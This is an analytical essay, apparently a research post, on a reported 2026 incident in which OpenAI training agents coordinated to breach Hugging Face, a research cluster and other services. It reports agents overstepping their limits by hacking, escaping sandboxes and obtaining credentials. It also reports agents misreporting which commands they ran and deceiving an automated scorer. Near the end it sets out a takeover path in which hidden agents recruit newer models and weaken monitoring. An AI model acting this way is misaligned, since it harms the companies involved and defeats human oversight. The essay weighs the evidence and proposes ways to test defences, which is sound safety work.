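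Luck also seems to have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. The investigators don't know why, but think something outside the agents probably ended their runs. The remaining agents went on to take more credentials and code, but activity on the message board fell sharply. If somebody at OpenAI had stopped those runs because of the attack, that would count as a safeguard, but it was more likely a coincidence, because OpenAI didn't discover the attack for another week.

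The best way to divide the credit would be to re-run the model from points in the July transcripts, give some of the agents different aims, and count how often they did something worse. Nobody can easily do this, because OpenAI restricted access to the model. The outside investigators couldn't use it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A commenter on LessWrong saw no good reason to make that restriction permanent. Restricting access was a sensible first step, but a small team could run the model on isolated computers. Without such a study, OpenAI is giving up some of its best evidence about how close the call was.

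### What stayed unseen

By 19 July, the agents had administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that the agents set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI, or sent their model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) elsewhere. Patel doubts that they did, "because we'd see the fires from space by now".

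That is an argument from a clean record. If a hidden copy had a 30% chance of causing visible trouble by the end of August, the absence of trouble is only about 1.4 times as likely without a hidden copy as with one. The ratio would be closer to 1 if the copy was trying not to attract attention. OpenAI has better evidence, since it removed the agents' known footholds, rebuilt the compromised cluster and isolated the models. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more version of the model, six days after its staff had reported the whole family shut down.

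The surviving records are incomplete too. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find. There was far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

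OpenAI's models also hacked four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which didn't name them. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned behaviour by its models during training and testing. Some of this behaviour was much less serious than a break-in, such as agents posting unwanted material on websites. OpenAI was still reviewing past activity, and the Hugging Face breach was the most severe case it had found so far.

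### A one-off, a security failure or a warning shot

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the tasks were impossible, the agents persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The main model was also a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

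But the three ingredients were linked. An agent with an impossible task keeps working for longer, and the longer it works, the more likely it is to find the message board. If the ingredients were unrelated and each had a one in ten chance of occurring, all three would occur together once in 1,000 tests. If the first has a one in ten chance, and each later one has a one in two chance once the one before it has happened, all three occur together once in 40 tests.

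The May events also make it hard to see the July attack as a one-off, because they began in training runs on ordinary tasks such as completing a spreadsheet. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, took part in the July attack, although without its usual protections. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping their sandboxes in internal tests. So the July attack may have been unusually large, but the behaviour behind it was not unusual.

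The breach may instead have been an ordinary security failure. OpenAI gave many agents the same login for a server with internet access, and left its monitors off during a hacking test. One reader of a post about the attack asked why the company hadn't run the tests on computers not connected to anything else. A human intruder could have exploited the same weaknesses, and most of them have known fixes.

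OpenAI at first saw the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. I think both descriptions are right. Better security could have prevented this breach, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were willing to do. That willingness matters more when a company gives an agent real access to its systems, because the agent may then no longer be confined to a sandbox.

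OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. If so, the main lesson is about future models, which may be just as willing to act this way and more capable. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution and that Anthropic should act as if the incident had happened there. OpenAI can call the circumstances unusual and the incident a warning without contradicting itself, as long as it doesn't conclude that removing those circumstances will remove the danger.

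Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the breach felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal view, not a finding of the joint investigation. She was measuring from the cheating publicly known six months earlier, which was typically a single agent editing the tests it had to pass or opening answer files.

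Cotra used the 50% figure to describe how far agents had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the probability of a takeover. She expected that within six months they would probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. In a passage she expanded on 30 August, she explained how this could lead to a takeover. The hidden agents would recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company handed over more and more of its work to them and governments came to depend on its systems.

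The facts behind Cotra's comparison are solid. Going from one agent that edits a test to 700 that attack a company together is a very large change. But nobody knows how to measure the remaining distance. The agents in July were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and Cotra says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Hiding for months from people who are looking for them may be a small step from there or a very large one. Her estimate is better read as a sign of how alarmed a well-informed investigator was than as a measurement.

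### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 19 and 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which runs could resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

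OpenAI had another reason for the pause besides the breach. It had found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, which committed it to pausing development at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause is therefore some evidence that OpenAI will stop when a model crosses a limit set in advance, but weaker evidence that it will stop because of a close call.

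Several of the changes address particular failures in July:

- OpenAI removed the software server from the research environment and put high-risk agents in more strongly isolated sandboxes.
- It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. This uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.
- When the most serious alarms sound, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
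- New training rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

The 30-minute rule may be the most valuable change. On 27 June, the staff on call confirmed that the activity was real and let the run continue. Under a rule like this, that confirmation would have been a reason to stop the run. The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are frequent, and cutting monitoring will be a tempting way to save money after a quiet year.

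### Whether the fixes have worked

Much of the later evidence is about what happened before the fixes. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents it had observed over the previous six months, a period mostly before the fixes. On 25 September, it added that agents had sent training and test data to outside services, but this had happened before the new safeguards. These disclosures make the July breach look less like a one-off, but they don't show whether OpenAI's controls have improved since. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection from research to public release, but a description of safeguards can't show how well they work.

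A quiet autumn wouldn't show much either. There were 15 weeks between the announcement of 18 August and the start of December. As a crude starting point, take one breach of this severity every 12 weeks, roughly the rate between early May and the end of July. If the fixes had achieved nothing, the chance of 15 weeks without another would be

$$e^{-15/12} \approx 0.29$$

A clean record over those weeks would therefore favour perfect fixes over useless ones by at most 3.5 to 1. But OpenAI had also paused some of its riskiest work. If that halved the number of opportunities for a breach, the ratio falls to about 1.9 to 1. If the public would also hear of only half of such breaches, it falls to about 1.4 to 1. A company that wants to show its fixes work needs to publish stronger evidence than the absence of another such breach.

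### Evidence that would separate the readings

The readings make different predictions about what OpenAI and other companies should find next.

| Evidence | If it was a one-off | If it was an ordinary security failure | If it was a warning shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour in old records and at other companies | Rare | Mostly where controls were weak | Widespread |
| Attempts by newer models to escape when their tasks are solvable | Very rare | Possibly common | Common, unless training improves |
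| Success of those attempts against the new controls | Hardly tested | Very rare | More frequent as models become more capable |

The evidence for the first row is already fairly strong. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies before its investigators went to OpenAI. OpenAI has since had to notify dozens of third parties. These facts count heavily against the breach being a one-off. They are less useful for judging the other two readings, because many of the known incidents happened where controls were weak.

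To tell those two readings apart, companies would have to publish separate figures for how often their models try to get out and how often they succeed. If attempts stay common but almost none succeed, even as models improve, that would support the ordinary security reading, although the models would still be willing to attack. If successes increase despite better controls, the warning applied beyond one badly protected server. The count of attempts should include those made during tasks that models can solve, because a fall in attempts after somebody removed all the impossible tasks would show only that those tasks had caused the attempts.

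Cotra's estimate needs a different kind of test, because she expects agents to become capable of maintaining a hidden operation. Researchers could have agents try this in a sealed copy of a company's network while a separate team looks for them. If the agents couldn't stay hidden for a day, even with every encouragement, they would seem far from that capability, but if they stayed hidden for weeks, they would seem close to it, whatever had happened at Hugging Face. An outside team with full access to the records of 13 to 19 July could also check whether anything like a hidden operation had already begun.

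The 30-minute rule is easier to test. OpenAI could stage alarms like the one on 27 June, without telling the staff on call which were drills, and publish how often the staff stopped the run in time.
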